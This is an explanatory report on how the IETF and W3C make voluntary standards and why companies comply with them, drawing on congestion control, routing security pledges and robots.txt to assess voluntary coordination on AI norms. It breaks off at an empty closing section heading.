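# What internet protocol governance reveals about voluntary coordination on AI norms

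## How the IETF and W3C make voluntary standards

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) and the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) write many of the technical standards that the internet and the web run on. Neither body can order anyone to use these standards, but companies follow many of them anyway, often alongside their competitors. That record appeals to people who want AI companies to observe common rules without waiting for legislation. In January 2025 the IETF chartered a working group, AIPREF, to give websites a standard way of saying whether AI developers may use their content. It is an open question whether a method developed for network engineering can also govern the conduct of AI companies.

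The IETF mostly standardises protocols, which are sets of rules for exchanging messages between computers. The rules specify what a message looks like, which side sends first, and what each side does when something goes wrong. When a browser opens a web page, it uses HTTP to request the page, and TCP and IP to carry the request and the response across the networks in between. The browser and the server may come from companies that have had no contact with each other, but they work together because programmers at both companies followed the same documents defining these protocols.

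### Who takes part and who pays

The IETF began in 1986 and has no members. Anyone can join a working group's mailing list, and by the IETF's count more than 7,000 people a year write a document, join a list discussion or attend a meeting. It holds three week-long meetings a year, each with 1,000 to 1,500 people attending in person and several hundred more online. The only fee it charges is for meetings.

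IETF Administration LLC (2026), the company that handles the IETF's finances, budgeted revenue of about $14.0 million for 2026, including about $4.6 million from meetings. The largest backer is the Internet Society, a non-profit. The IETF (2024) put the Society's support at $47.1 million for 2024 to 2029, and IETF Administration LLC's *Statement of Activity* (2025) records a cash contribution of $7.3 million for 2025, just over half of that year's budgeted revenue.

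The largest input to standards work is participants' time, which doesn't appear in any budget. Everyone at the IETF formally takes part as an individual volunteer, including engineers whose employers pay them to be there. Under this rule, participants speak for themselves, but that doesn't make them independent of their employers. A large company can afford to send people to every meeting on a document it cares about, while a small publisher usually can't.

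The W3C, which the web's inventor Tim Berners-Lee founded in 1994, works on things closer to what users see, such as the style sheets that lay out a page, accessibility guidelines and many of the functions that browsers offer to programmers. Unlike the IETF, it has members, some 350 companies, universities, public bodies and other organisations that appoint people to its working groups and pay annual fees based largely on their revenue and country. Outsiders can comment on drafts, and a working group can invite individual experts to join, but only members have a right to a seat.

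### From a draft to an RFC

Suppose an engineer wants websites to have a standard way to tell visiting programs how many pages they may fetch per minute. She writes up the idea and posts it as an Internet-Draft, which anyone may do on any topic. The draft has no formal standing and lapses after six months unless she revises it. *The Internet Standards Process* (Bradner, 1996), the IETF rulebook also known as RFC 2026, tells vendors never to claim compliance with an Internet-Draft. So when a company announces that it has submitted a standard to the IETF, an employee may only have posted a draft.

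To get further, the engineer usually needs a working group, which has a charter, one or more chairs and a public mailing list. If the group adopts her draft, it takes control of the text. She may stay on as editor, recording what the group decides. When the chairs think the work is finished, they issue a last call, a final request for objections within the group. They then recommend the document to the area director, the member of the Internet Engineering Steering Group who oversees that subject.

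The steering group reviews the draft's technical quality and issues another last call, this time to the whole IETF. The call runs for at least two weeks, or four if the draft did not come from a working group, and anyone may comment. The steering group need not follow the recommendation submitted with the draft. It can approve the draft, publish it in a different category or send it back. After approval, editors prepare the text and publish it with a number in the RFC series (short for Request for Comments, a title used since 1969). Anyone who thinks a working group ignored their view or made a technical mistake can complain to the chair, then to the area director, then to the steering group, and finally to the Internet Architecture Board.

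Not all RFCs are standards, since the series also includes informational and experimental documents. *The Internet Standards Process* (Salz and Bradner, 2026), a June 2026 draft meant to replace the 1996 rulebook, describes two grades of standard. A Proposed Standard needs a stable text, community review and no known technical gaps, but it usually doesn't need working software. To become an Internet Standard, a specification needs at least two independent implementations that work with each other and are widely deployed. It must also have no unused features that make it much harder to implement.

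Most IETF standards never advance from Proposed Standard to Internet Standard, and the industry routinely builds on Proposed Standards. In 1996, Bradner told implementers to treat them as immature, but Salz and Bradner now call them fit to deploy.

The W3C asks for implementations earlier than the IETF, where a specification can become a Proposed Standard without any users. W3C working groups publish working drafts and then a Candidate Recommendation, which in effect invites developers to implement the specification and report back. To reach the final status, Recommendation, a group must show adequate implementation experience, and in practice groups aim for two independent implementations of each feature. W3C members then review the result. A specification that no browser maker will implement therefore tends to stall before it becomes a Recommendation.

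### Rough consensus

At each of these steps, someone has to judge whether a group agrees. In an IETF working group, the chair makes that judgment, and the test is rough consensus. *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick 2014, RFC 7282) explains rough consensus as a rule about objections. A chair who asks whether everyone is happy with format A will hear complaints, then more complaints about format B, and will wrongly conclude that the group is deadlocked. Resnick recommends that the chair instead ask who cannot live with A, and why.

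Suppose someone objects to the engineer's draft because pages differ in size, which makes a page limit a poor measure of server load. The group may agree and change the draft. It may also agree but leave the draft alone because it judges that counting bytes would complicate every program that has to read the limit. Either way, it has answered the objection. Resnick requires the group to have weighed the point and to be able to give the objector a reason. The group doesn't meet that requirement just because many people reply that the objection is invalid.

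The number of people on each side therefore matters very little. Resnick imagines a hundred participants who support a protocol and a handful who warn that it will congest the network and can't slow its traffic when that happens. If nobody answers the warning, there is no consensus, however many people say the document is ready. He then imagines that the group has already answered an objection, but the objector recruits a hundred people to repeat it, including sales and marketing staff from the objector's company. The chair asks the newcomers for new information and, if they offer none, may declare rough consensus despite their objections. In a body that anyone can join, this is the main protection against a company that floods the mailing list.

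Resnick also argues that a settlement isn't always consensus, even if nobody is still objecting. An objector may have given up from exhaustion without agreeing. Or two camps may have stopped attacking each other's proposals and put both into the document, which leaves two unsolved problems instead of one.

At IETF meetings, a chair sometimes asks people to hum for one option and then for the other to decide where to start the discussion. Newcomers mistake this for an anonymous vote, which the IETF could hardly hold because it has no members and therefore no electorate. If option A gets the louder hum, the quickest next step is probably to ask the people who dislike A for their reasons. If one of them points out a fatal flaw, the group drops A despite the louder hum. Working groups have also tossed a coin to choose a starting point. Resnick grants that a show of hands would work as well, but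 it encourages people to count. Whichever method it uses, the group makes its final decisions on the mailing list.

Resnick may be describing the IETF partly as he would like it to be. In its 1994 guidelines, the IETF said that the "dominant view" of a group should prevail and allowed balloting as a way to find it. *Review of: draft-resnick-on-consensus-05* (2013) criticized his draft for presenting "fundamental enhancements to existing IETF practice" as clarification. Resnick conceded in the published text that his view departs from some earlier descriptions and that many current practices don't live up to it.

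His examples also all concern engineering, such as congestion, untested algorithms and the effort of rewriting code. A chair with good technical judgement can tell whether a group has answered such objections. An objection such as "this would ruin my company's business" is harder to settle, because no technical reply can answer it. The chair can still find that the group considered the objection and decided to go ahead, but the objector has no duty to use the resulting standard.

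### Where the slogan came from

The phrase "rough consensus" became famous through a slide that David Clark, an MIT computer scientist who had long worked on the internet's design, showed at an IETF meeting in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in July 1992. *The Internet and the Advantages of Autocratic Design, 1970s–1990s* (Russell, 2014) describes the week of the meeting as tense. Most of the slides in *A Cloudy Crystal Ball* (Clark, 1992) deal with security and the strain of growth. Near the end, Clark asked how the community should manage change, contrasting open process with closed and quick with slow. IETF participants still quote the lines below that list: "We reject: kings, presidents and voting. We believe in: rough consensus and running code." Running code means working implementations, which count as evidence that a specification is sound.

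The same slide calls OSI "the standards elephant of yesterday". Open Systems Interconnection was a rival plan for connecting the world's computers, which committees of the International Organization for Standardization began in 1977. The historian Andrew Russell recounts its history in IEEE Spectrum's *OSI* (2013). By the mid-1980s computer makers, European governments and the US Department of Defense all backed it. In 1988 the US Department of Commerce ordered that computers government agencies bought after August 1990 use OSI. By the mid-1990s the project was dead, and the internet's TCP/IP had become the standard for global networking.

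OSI was also open, so Russell's evidence doesn't support reading this as a victory of open volunteers over closed bureaucrats. OSI's rules let any interested party join the design work, and the parties had incompatible aims. Computer scientists wanted each packet of data to travel on its own, while telephone engineers wanted something closer to a telephone line. They couldn't agree, so they put both options into the standard, which is the kind of horse-trade that Resnick later warned against.

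Free choice only partly explains the spread of TCP/IP. The US government paid for its development and subsidised building it into popular operating systems. On 1 January 1983 the Pentagon's research agency stopped supporting the old protocol on its network, the ARPANET, so its contractors had to switch or lose their connection. Businesses later found that they could implement TCP/IP for free, while makers of OSI equipment had to buy each paper copy of the standards. In *OSI*, a reply to Russell on an internet history mailing list, Chiappa (2013) thought that Russell's article dwelt too much on process and too little on TCP/IP's head start in users, since a network is worth more when more people are on it.

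Russell himself had changed his mind. When he first wrote about the contest, in *'Rough consensus and running code' and the Internet-OSI standards war* (2006), he used OSI as a foil for the internet, and OSI veterans then told him what he had missed. In his newer account, Russell wrote that the engineers at the 1992 meeting threw out their leaders for the heresy of recommending OSI technology. Crocker (2013), from the internet side, called this a gross mischaracterisation in *OSI*, on the same mailing list. He was on the steering group at the time and thought the OSI protocol in question had a reasonable chance of winning. He said the engineers revolted because the Internet Activities Board picked it before the community had finished comparing the candidates. If Crocker is right, Clark aimed his line about kings at the internet's own board at least as much as at OSI.

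### Agreement, adoption and obedience

OSI had agreed texts and a government mandate, and it still failed to win the market. The IETF has also had trouble getting standards adopted. It defined IPv6, the successor to the internet's addressing system, in the mid-1990s, but could not make anyone adopt it sooner than they wanted to. In 2013, IPv6 carried about 1 percent of traffic, according to IEEE Spectrum, though it has spread much further since. *IETF Mission Statement* (Alvestrand, 2004) defines a standard as a description of how to do a thing, for those who want to do it, and disclaims "any attempt to police its usage".

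Once most protocols are adopted, compliance largely follows, because software that departs too far from the protocol fails to connect. But a crawler, a program that fetches web pages automatically, can ignore the engineer's page limit and still get its pages. If a website publishes a limit of ten, the crawler can keep to it or fetch a thousand pages a minute. The limit is a preference signal, a machine-readable request that the recipient is technically free to ignore. If the website's server counted the crawler's requests and refused the eleventh, that would be a technical barrier, and the crawler's owner would have to get around it or give up.

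Robots.txt, a file listing the paths a website's owner wants crawlers to avoid, is a preference signal. So was Do Not Track, a browser setting for asking websites not to track the user, and so is whatever AIPREF produces. A company can adopt such a signal, by building software that reads it and announcing support, and still disregard the request when it is inconvenient. Promises about AI safety have the same weakness, since a company can sign one and break it without causing any technical failure.

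People can agree on a standard that nobody adopts, and those who do adopt it may not follow it. The IETF and the W3C have procedures that are good at producing agreement, and the W3C also requires implementations, which give some early evidence of adoption. Neither body has a procedure for making adopters comply. The question for AI norms is what, besides a well-drafted text, would lead a company to honor a request that it could ignore without technical consequences.

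## When following a voluntary standard pays

Breaking an interoperability standard, which lets systems work together, mostly hurts the company that breaks it. But when a company breaks a norm of restraint, such as honoring opt-outs from AI training, it keeps the profit and the harm falls on others. Two simple games from game theory show why the internet's success with interoperability doesn't automatically carry over to restraint.

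### Two games

Suppose two companies each choose a message format, A or B, for software that has to exchange data. Each cell in this table lists the first company's payoff, then the second company's. The payoffs are invented.

| | Second company uses A | Second company uses B |
|---|---|---|
| First company uses A | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| First company uses B | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

If both companies use A and one switches to B, its payoff drops from 3 to 0, so neither wants to switch. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain by changing only its own choice. Both using B is also an equilibrium, even though both would prefer A. In a coordination game like this, the companies mainly need a way to settle on the same format, and a published standard gives them one. Once they have adopted it, nobody has to police it. Moving from B to A is still hard, because the first company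 to switch gets 0 until the other follows.

Now suppose the two companies send crawlers to the same small website, which asks for no more than ten page requests a minute.

| | Second company keeps the limit | Second company ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| First company keeps the limit | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| First company ignores it | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If only one company ignores the limit, it gets fresher pages than its rival. If both ignore it, the server slows down and both do worse than if both had kept to it. But each company gains by ignoring the limit whatever the other does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the other keeps to the limit, and 2 instead of 1 if the other ignores it. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both ignore the limit and end up with 2 each. Even if a standards body wrote down the limit and persuaded both companies to endorse it, the numbers in the table would stay the same.

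The table leaves out the website's owner, who pays for the server. In a prisoner's dilemma, the companies hurt each other, so both have a reason to want a rule that binds them both. When the harm falls entirely on outsiders, the companies may be better off if they all ignore the norm. Something outside the game then has to make ignoring the norm worse for them than following it.

### The compliance condition

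A company has reason to honour a preference signal when

p × (A + R + F) > V + C

This inequality is this report's shorthand and does not come from a published model. The left side is the expected loss from ignoring the signal, where p is the chance that someone detects the breach and traces it to the company, A is the access the company would lose (a website might block its crawler, for example), R is the damage to its reputation, and F is any legal penalty. The right side is the cost of obeying the signal, where V is the value of the forbidden use and C is the cost of building and running software that reads and obeys the signal.

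In an invented example, the forbidden use is worth 8 and the software costs 2, so obeying costs 10. A company that gets caught loses 40. Obeying then pays if p, the probability of getting caught, is above 10/40, or 0.25. If the forbidden use is worth 18 instead, p has to exceed 0.5. If the people the company has wronged can only inflict a loss of 8, obeying doesn't pay even when detection is certain.

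A crawler that passes itself off as an ordinary browser lowers p, and because p multiplies everything else on the left, this weakens blocking, bad publicity and the law. Interoperability standards rarely have this problem because a failed connection is obvious, so p is close to 1. For these standards, A is the value of being connected.

Nobody could estimate all six quantities for a real company with much confidence. The inequality is more useful for identifying which of them a proposed remedy would change. For instance, a better-drafted specification may lower C, but it does not change V.

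### What successful protocols had in common

*What Makes for a Successful Protocol?* (RFC 5218; Thaler and Aboba, 2008) examines what successful protocols had in common, counting a protocol as successful if it met its original goals and was widely deployed. Early success depended mostly on meeting a real need and on being deployable in steps, so that early adopters benefited even if the rest of the internet hadn't adopted the protocol. Open specifications and free code helped when rival protocols were otherwise similar. Technical quality made little difference to early success, and Thaler and Aboba remark that many successful protocols would fail the IETF steering group's review today.

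They also argue that protocols succeed most easily when the people who have to do the work are the ones who benefit. The early web met this condition, since only the people who ran browsers and servers had to change anything. So did SSH, a protocol for logging in securely to a distant computer. Its competitors needed extra infrastructure, possibly run by organisations that would not benefit from it.

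Network operators had little incentive to support multicast between networks. With multicast, a broadcaster could send one copy of a video stream, and routers along the way would duplicate it for each viewer. Every router on the path had to support it, but most of the benefit went to the application. Operators that charged by bandwidth also stood to sell less. The industry mostly sent each viewer a separate copy instead.

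Some protocols are useful only once others adopt them, and Thaler and Aboba warn that their first users lose out if nobody follows. Those users are in the same position as the company that gets 0 for moving first in the coordination game. The problem is worse for a preference signal, because the website benefits while the crawler's operator pays for the software and gives up any use of the content that the website forbids.

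Thaler and Aboba derived their factors from eight case studies, so those cases can't also be used to test the factors. Congestion control and routing security are better tests of the compliance condition because when a company adopts either, part of the benefit goes to strangers.

### Congestion control: restraint by default

When an internet link is full, routers drop packets, and the sending computers have to respond. In the mid-1980s, many of them resent packets that had already arrived or were still on their way. The extra traffic crowded out useful traffic, a condition engineers call congestion collapse. Starting in 1986, network researcher Van Jacobson developed methods that make a sender slow down when its packets go missing. *Congestion Control Principles* (Floyd, 2000) credits these methods with preventing further collapse, and TCP now requires them.

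TCP therefore contains both kinds of standard. Computers must follow some of its rules to connect and exchange data. The rule about slowing down is a norm of restraint. A computer that breaks it can still connect, and may get its file sooner at its neighbours' expense. Floyd feared that a vendor would advertise a "faster TCP", that rivals would do the same, and that the race would end with no effective congestion control. Some browsers were already taking more bandwidth without altering TCP, by opening several connections to the same server. In response, the HTTP standard set a limit of two.

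Floyd includes a simulation of the damage. Three TCP senders share a link with a fourth sender that never slows down, and the fourth sender's packets must then cross a much narrower link. When the fourth sender transmits very little, 99 percent of the shared link's capacity does useful work. When it transmits more than the whole shared link can carry, that share falls to 11 percent, and the three TCP senders get 2.4 percent between them. The fourth sender gains nothing from the extra packets, because the narrow link can't deliver them. So although the simulation is good evidence of the harm, we can learn little from it about how tempting it is to cheat.

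This norm looks weak by the compliance condition. A user who tampered with TCP would probably never be caught, and would face no fine. Floyd quotes a 1984 suggestion that the network disconnect computers that ignore requests to slow down, and notes that researchers were still proposing such penalties in 2000. *Promoting the Use of End-to-End Congestion Control in the Internet*, which Floyd wrote with Kevin Fall, is one of those proposals. According to *Selfish Behavior and Stability of the Internet*, by Akella, Seshan and colleagues, the conventional view was that stability depended on "socially responsible" senders.

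Most senders behaved responsibly without deciding to, because congestion control comes with the operating system and few people know it's there. Papadimitriou (2011), in *Open Issues in Internet Congestion Control*, noted that many versions of Linux shipped with an algorithm called CUBIC switched on. Ordinary users comply without any effort and would have to work to cheat. The few organisations that write operating systems or run very large services make the real choice. Their customers share the congested links, so these organisations probably have more reason to be careful than any single user does.

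Defaults can just as easily spread a departure from the standard. CUBIC was non-standard when Papadimitriou wrote. In 2016 Google introduced another algorithm, BBR, which can take more than an equal share of a link when it competes with CUBIC. *Evaluation of TCP Congestion Control for Public High-Performance Wide-Area Networks* (2026) describes CUBIC as dominant and the first version of BBR as widely deployed, and reports that Google uses the third version for its search site and YouTube.

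In *Are we heading towards a BBR-dominant Internet?*, Mishra, Tiu and Leong (2022) predicted that senders would settle into a mix of CUBIC and BBR in which none could gain speed by switching. That would stop the race Floyd feared without enforcement. But in *The game theory behind running CUBIC and BBR on the Internet*, Mishra (2021) had warned that the internet doesn't strictly follow game theory, and that engineers choosing an algorithm care about more than speed.

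### Routing security: slow until large networks acted

The internet consists of tens of thousands of networks, which use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce which blocks of addresses they can reach. BGP has no built-in way to check these announcements, so a network can claim someone else's addresses, by mistake or on purpose, and draw in traffic meant for those addresses.

The Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI), introduced in 2012, offers a partial defence. The holder of an address block signs a record naming the network that may announce it. Other networks then check announcements against these records and reject any that conflict. Announcements for blocks with no record still get through.

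Signing takes little effort and protects the signer's own addresses if others check. Rejecting bad routes mostly protects other people, and a mistake can cut off legitimate traffic. *Mind Your MANRS* (Du, Testart and colleagues, 2022) adds that a hijacked route usually harms an internet provider's customer rather than the provider. Thaler and Aboba's argument about who bears the burden and who benefits therefore implies that signing should be common and rejecting much less so, which matches the figures.

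*Routing security in APAC* (2026), by the Asia-Pacific address registry APNIC, reports that in February 2026, 60.3 percent of routes in IPv4, the older and still widely used addressing system, had valid records. But route checking protected only 26.6 percent of the points from which APNIC measured. *Beyond origin validation* (Servillo, Spadaccino and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of more than 28,000 networks in which 36.2 percent did no checking and 12.3 percent had full protection. The share of routes with valid records has risen since February. On 15 July, NSRC's *IPv4 R&E Routing Table Report* (2026) counted valid records for 711,079 of 1,054,376 address blocks, or 67 percent, as seen from one research network.

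China accounts for much of the recent rise. Kentik's *China Rolls out the ROAs* reports that valid coverage there went from 4 to 81 percent between April and July 2026, after the national registry published records for the country's major carriers, so the increase didn't require separate decisions by thousands of small networks.

Large networks have mattered even more for rejecting bad routes. AT&T and the African operators Workonline and SEACOM began doing so in 2019, as the blogger benjojo recorded at the time. Snijders (2020) announced in *NTT/AS2914 enabled RPKI OV 'invalid = reject' EBGP policies* that the Japanese carrier NTT had followed. Madory (2024) reported in *RPKI ROV Deployment Reaches Major Milestone* that by April 2024 all but one of the largest backbones, those that don't pay anyone else to carry their traffic, were rejecting invalid routes.

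A bad route usually has to cross one of these backbones to spread worldwide. Madory and Snijders (2023), in *Exploring the Latest RPKI ROV Adoption Numbers*, estimated that invalid routes reached only a third to a half as much of the internet as they otherwise would, even though Cloudflare had found that 6.5 percent of measured networks were effectively protected. In January 2023 a Pakistani operator accidentally announced addresses belonging to the French company Orange. Orange had signed its records, and the false route reached only a quarter of Kentik's monitoring points.

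The backbones thus added a large A to the left side of the condition. In January 2024 an intruder logged in to the account of Orange's Spanish subsidiary at the European address registry with the password "ripeadmin" and altered its records. Other networks began rejecting the company's own routes, and one of those routes fell below 20 percent of its normal reach. RPKI now works much like an interoperability standard for a network whose announcements conflict with its records, but a network that only fails to check other networks' routes still faces no penalty of this kind.

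Operators have not deployed BGPsec, a stronger defence meant to protect the whole path a route has taken. Servillo and colleagues call partial deployment close to worthless, because a single network on the path that doesn't use BGPsec strips out the security information. Madory and Snijders disagree. They reconstruct a 2022 hijack of Amazon's addresses and conclude that BGPsec would have stopped it even if only Amazon and one neighbouring backbone had used it. Their example shows that adopters benefit when they connect directly to each other, but a small network far from any other adopter would still gain very little from paying to deploy it.

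### What a pledge added

In 2014 a group of operators started Mutually Agreed Norms for Routing Security (MANRS), a programme whose members promise to register their routes and filter out bad ones. It is closer to an AI safety pledge than RPKI is, because its members promise conduct. The Internet Society's *Highlights from the First MANRS Community Meeting of 2026* (2026) reports that the programme grew from 13 operators at the start to more than 1,300 participants by June 2026, though monthly growth has flattened.

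Du and colleagues checked members' behaviour in May 2022 and found that 95 percent of member internet providers met the registration requirement and 83 percent of member networks met the filtering requirement. The second figure overstates how well members filtered, because it includes networks that passed on no routes and so had nothing to filter. Of the 435 that did pass on customers' routes, 301 (69 percent) complied fully, but none of the 24 large ones did. Full compliance meant not letting through a single bad announcement, which is hard for a large network, and the typical large member let through only 2.5 percent.

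Members did better than non-members on most measures. Small members were about two and a half times as likely to have valid RPKI records for all their routes. But careful networks may be more likely to join, and the comparison can't separate that from any effect of the pledge. Du and colleagues also cite a 2019 study of blocking outgoing traffic with forged sender addresses, a recommended practice that almost entirely benefits other networks. The study found no evidence that members were more likely to do this properly.

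The Internet Society, which ran MANRS at the time, could see which members fell short. It sent members private monthly reports and declined to name offenders. So p in the condition was high, but R was close to zero because the people who might have thought less of an offender never found out. When the programme surveyed its community for the June 2026 meeting, respondents asked for stronger auditing rather than stricter rules.

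### What the condition leaves out

None of this fully explains why the backbones started rejecting bad routes when they faced no penalty for carrying them. On a network operators' mailing list in June 2020, Saku Ytti wrote that his company had deployed RPKI because customers wanted it. Mark Tinka (2020) answered that none of his own company's customers had ever asked, and joked that pestering Job Snijders of NTT for months might not count as customer demand. These are two people's recollections, but they suggest that some engineers did the work because they thought a well-run network should, and because colleagues elsewhere would notice. The condition includes reputation only as something a company loses when it's caught, so it leaves out professional pride and employees who talk their employers into something unprofitable.

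It also treats each decision as a one-off. Suppose instead that the two crawler companies face the same choice every month and each can see what the other did. Each keeps to the limit until the other breaks it, then ignores it for good. Breaking the limit raises a company's payoff from 3 to 4 this month and lowers it from 3 to 2 in every later month. A company does at least as well by keeping to the limit if it values next month's payoff at least half as much as this month's. Backbone operators are in roughly this position, since they exchange traffic every day and know each other by name. The same reasoning doesn't apply to a crawler company and a small publisher, because the publisher may never learn who fetched its pages, and withholding them would do little harm to a company that can fetch millions of other pages.

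## How robots.txt works and why it has lasted

The major search engines adopted robots.txt in the 1990s and have largely followed it since, even though, by that reasoning, a search company has little incentive to care what the owner of a small website wants. Whether this is a good precedent for AI companies depends on why the search engines complied.

### A convention among crawler authors

Early crawlers, then usually called robots, could be a nuisance to the sites they visited. Some sent requests faster than a server could answer, or fetched the same files repeatedly. Others followed links that set off programs on the server, and could accidentally vote in online polls. Martijn Koster, who worked for the British company Nexor, described in *Robots in the Web* (1995) a robot that crashed his server with 170 requests in a row.

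Koster had proposed a remedy the year before in *Important* (1994), a message to a mailing list for web developers. He suggested that each site keep a text file at a fixed address listing the places robots should avoid. Nobody would have to change a server, a browser or a protocol. He asked readers not to argue about whether robots were good or bad, and reported that the major robot authors liked the idea.

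On 30 June 1994 a separate mailing list for robot authors settled the text. The Web Robots Pages' *A Standard for Robot Exclusion* (1994) describes it as a consensus between most robot authors and other interested people. No standards body backed it, and Koster wrote that it was "not enforced by anybody". Three days later, in *ANNOUNCE* (1994), he told web developers that most working robots already used the file or soon would. Adoption followed quickly because the people who agreed on the text also wrote the robots it applied to.

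### Why the RFC took until 2022

Koster wanted a formal standard early on. In *Evaluation of the Standard for Robots Exclusion*, Koster (1996) recommended that any future version be an RFC or have the W3C's backing. That December he posted an Internet-Draft, *A Method for Web Robots Control* (1996). The draft expired in June 1997 and never became an RFC, most likely because crawlers were already reading robots.txt and nobody needed one.

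The informal version left gaps, which programmers filled in different ways. Google's *Formalizing the Robots Exclusion Protocol Specification* (2019) gave this as the reason for trying again to formalize the protocol. By then, about half a billion websites relied on it. Google wrote the new draft with Koster and says that webmasters and other search engines helped.

The draft reached the steering group through an area director's sponsorship rather than a working group, and IESG's *Protocol Action* records "some expression of dismay" about that route. The first last call was for an informational document with a clause forbidding derivative works. Participants objected strongly to the clause and wanted a standards-track document, so the steering group held a second last call on a revised draft. When a participant questioned details of that draft, one of its defenders replied on the IETF's last-call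 list that "large consumers of robots.txt files" (the companies that run crawlers) had agreed to each decision.

The IETF published RFC 9309 as a Proposed Standard on 9 September 2022. Its authors are Koster and three Google employees.

### What a crawler does with the file

Suppose a crawler called ExampleBot is about to fetch a page from a website. Under the rules in *Robots Exclusion Protocol* (Koster, Illyes and colleagues, 2022), it first requests the file /robots.txt from the top level of the site. Its next step depends on the server's reply.

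| Reply to the request for robots.txt | What the crawler does |
|---|---|
| The file arrives | Follows every rule it can parse |
| A redirect to another address | Should follow at least five in a row, then may treat the file as missing |
| An error from 400 to 499, such as "not found" | May fetch anything on the site |
| An error from 500 to 599, or a network failure | Must stay away from the whole site |

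If the server failure lasts a long time, such as 30 days, the crawler may treat the file as missing or keep using an old copy. Otherwise it shouldn't use a saved copy for more than 24 hours, so a website that changes its rules may have to wait a day for crawlers to notice.

Next the crawler looks for its own name in the file, which is divided into groups. Each group starts with one or more User-agent lines naming crawlers, followed by the rules for them. ExampleBot follows the group that names it, regardless of capitalization, and combines the rules if several groups name it. If no group names it, it follows the group marked with an asterisk. If there is no such group either, it may crawl the whole site.

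Finally it compares the address of the page with the paths in its group. Among the rules that match, the one with the longest path wins, and Allow wins a tie. If no rule matches, the crawler may fetch the page. Here is an invented file:

```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /drafts/

User-agent: ExampleBot
Disallow: /reports/
Allow: /reports/summary/
```

Both of ExampleBot's rules match /reports/summary/2026.html, but the longer path takes precedence. The Allow path has 17 characters and the Disallow path has 9, so ExampleBot may fetch the page. Only the Disallow rule matches /reports/data.csv, so it may not fetch that file. A crawler with its own group ignores the general one, so ExampleBot may also fetch everything under /drafts/, which can surprise a website's owner. An owner who wants to keep every crawler out of the drafts has to repeat the /drafts/ rule in ExampleBot's group.

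This file also shows why Google complained of ambiguity. The 1994 convention had no Allow line, so a crawler following it would ignore that line and stay out of the summaries. Koster's 1996 draft included Allow but required crawlers to use the first matching rule, which here is the Disallow. Only a crawler that follows the RFC would fetch the summary page.

The versions also differ on what a crawler should do if the server refuses it the robots.txt file with a 401 or 403 error. In 1996 Koster recommended that the crawler stay off the site entirely. The RFC treats the file as missing, so a website that refuses crawlers everything, including robots.txt, has formally placed no restriction on them.

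Much of the RFC says what crawlers "MUST" do, but that only defines what counts as following the protocol. In their introduction, Koster and colleagues say crawlers "are requested to honor" the rules, which "are not a form of access authorization". An owner who wants to keep a page private needs a password or something similar. Listing the page in robots.txt may even make it easier to find, because anyone can read the file.

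### Why search engines went along with it

Robots.txt is still the main way to give crawlers instructions. Hoffmann, Goergens and colleagues examined about four million domains in *From robots.txt to ai.txt* and found robots.txt dominant over newer files written with AI in mind. The compliance condition from the previous section helps explain why it has lasted.

Building a crawler that obeys robots.txt takes little work. The format is plain text with a few rules, and programmers soon had free code for reading it. Bray (2003) advised people writing their own crawlers to respect the file and added that plenty of good libraries already handled it correctly.

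Crawler operators also often gave up very little by obeying. One of Koster's example files excludes an "infinite URL space", where a program on the server creates a new page with another link each time a crawler follows one. A crawler that ignored the rule would waste its own time as well as the server's. Rules like this one work more like a coordination standard than a norm of restraint, since the site owner and the crawler's operator both want the crawler to stay out.

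Misbehaviour was also easy to see, at least at first. Crawlers sent their names when they requested pages, and Koster kept a public list of the active ones. In 1995 he wrote of "considerable public pressure" on them to comply. An exchange from October 1994 shows what such pressure could be like. Nick Arnett, a developer, warned that his crawler would hit servers "fairly hard". Fielding (1994), in *Re*, called this "just plain irresponsible" on the web developers' mailing list, and Connolly (1994), in *No Nasty Robots!*, continued the thread. The complaint was about server load, not robots.txt, but any crawler author on the list could see that carelessness would draw public criticism. Later, a few search engines did most of the crawling that website owners cared about. They were large, well-known companies, and they had to revisit the same sites to keep their indexes fresh.

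Search engines also sent websites visitors in return for copying their pages. In *Crawlers, adversaries, and exclusions*, Ted Hardie (2024), who shepherded the RFC through the IETF, argues that the convention worked partly because each side had an interest in the other's success. He adds that websites could always block a crawler's network addresses or feed it garbage, and that the operator of a crawler that collected confidential information might have to answer to a regulator.

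### The sceptical reading

This evidence also supports a less flattering explanation, that search engines obeyed because websites rarely asked for anything they wanted to refuse. A 1990s programming book from O'Reilly says that many server administrators welcomed robots because customers would find them through search listings. Koster noted in 1996 that few sites wrote separate rules for particular robots. Even now, according to the web-scraping company Zyte, sites in fields that depend on being found, such as logistics and agriculture, are the least likely to name specific crawlers in robots.txt.

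The Internet Archive's *Robots.txt meant for search engines don't work well for web archives* (2017) reports that many sites were excluding print versions of recipes, search result pages, and large files. A search engine loses almost nothing by skipping the second copy of a recipe, but an archive trying to preserve each site as a visitor saw it loses part of the site. The post announced that the Internet Archive intended to stop relying on robots.txt.

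The Internet Archive objected to robots.txt mainly because of parked domains. When a business closed, whoever took over its web address would often post a robots.txt file that blocked all crawlers. The Archive applied current rules to old copies as well, so all the saved pages from the business's site disappeared from the Wayback Machine. The Archive received complaints about this almost daily. A few months before the announcement, it had stopped consulting robots.txt on US government and military sites, which had caused no problems. It now planned to go further, and offered to handle removal requests by email.

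Most of the readers who commented were pleased. One was less sure. He ran tools.ietf.org, a volunteer site for IETF participants, on donated hardware, and used robots.txt to steer crawlers away from pages that took a lot of computing power to generate. He was happy for crawlers to visit even those pages if they did so gently. On the blog inkdroid (2017), Ed Summers called the file an imperfect but necessary part of the conversation between publishers and archives, and urged the Archive to reconsider.

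The Archive stopped obeying robots.txt once it got in the way of its work, and nobody punished it, which supports the sceptics. But before 2017 it had spent years hiding material it badly wanted to show, which is hard to explain if crawlers obeyed only when doing so didn't interfere with their work. When it stopped, it publicly explained why and offered another way to opt out. Archive-It, its subscription service for libraries, still follows robots.txt unless a user overrides it.

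The Archive's founder, Brewster Kahle, also doubts that robots.txt files reflect what website owners want. In *prevent robots.txt entries from becoming law* (2025), he wrote that technical staff often add a rule for a temporary problem and never remove it. He recalled a deputy librarian of Congress who repeatedly tried and failed to have an exclusion removed from public-domain material on the library's own website.

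The sceptical reading seems mostly right about search engines. Their record is good evidence that companies will follow a convention when doing so is easy and benefits both sides, but much weaker evidence that they would still follow it if websites began to refuse them something valuable.

### What AI changed

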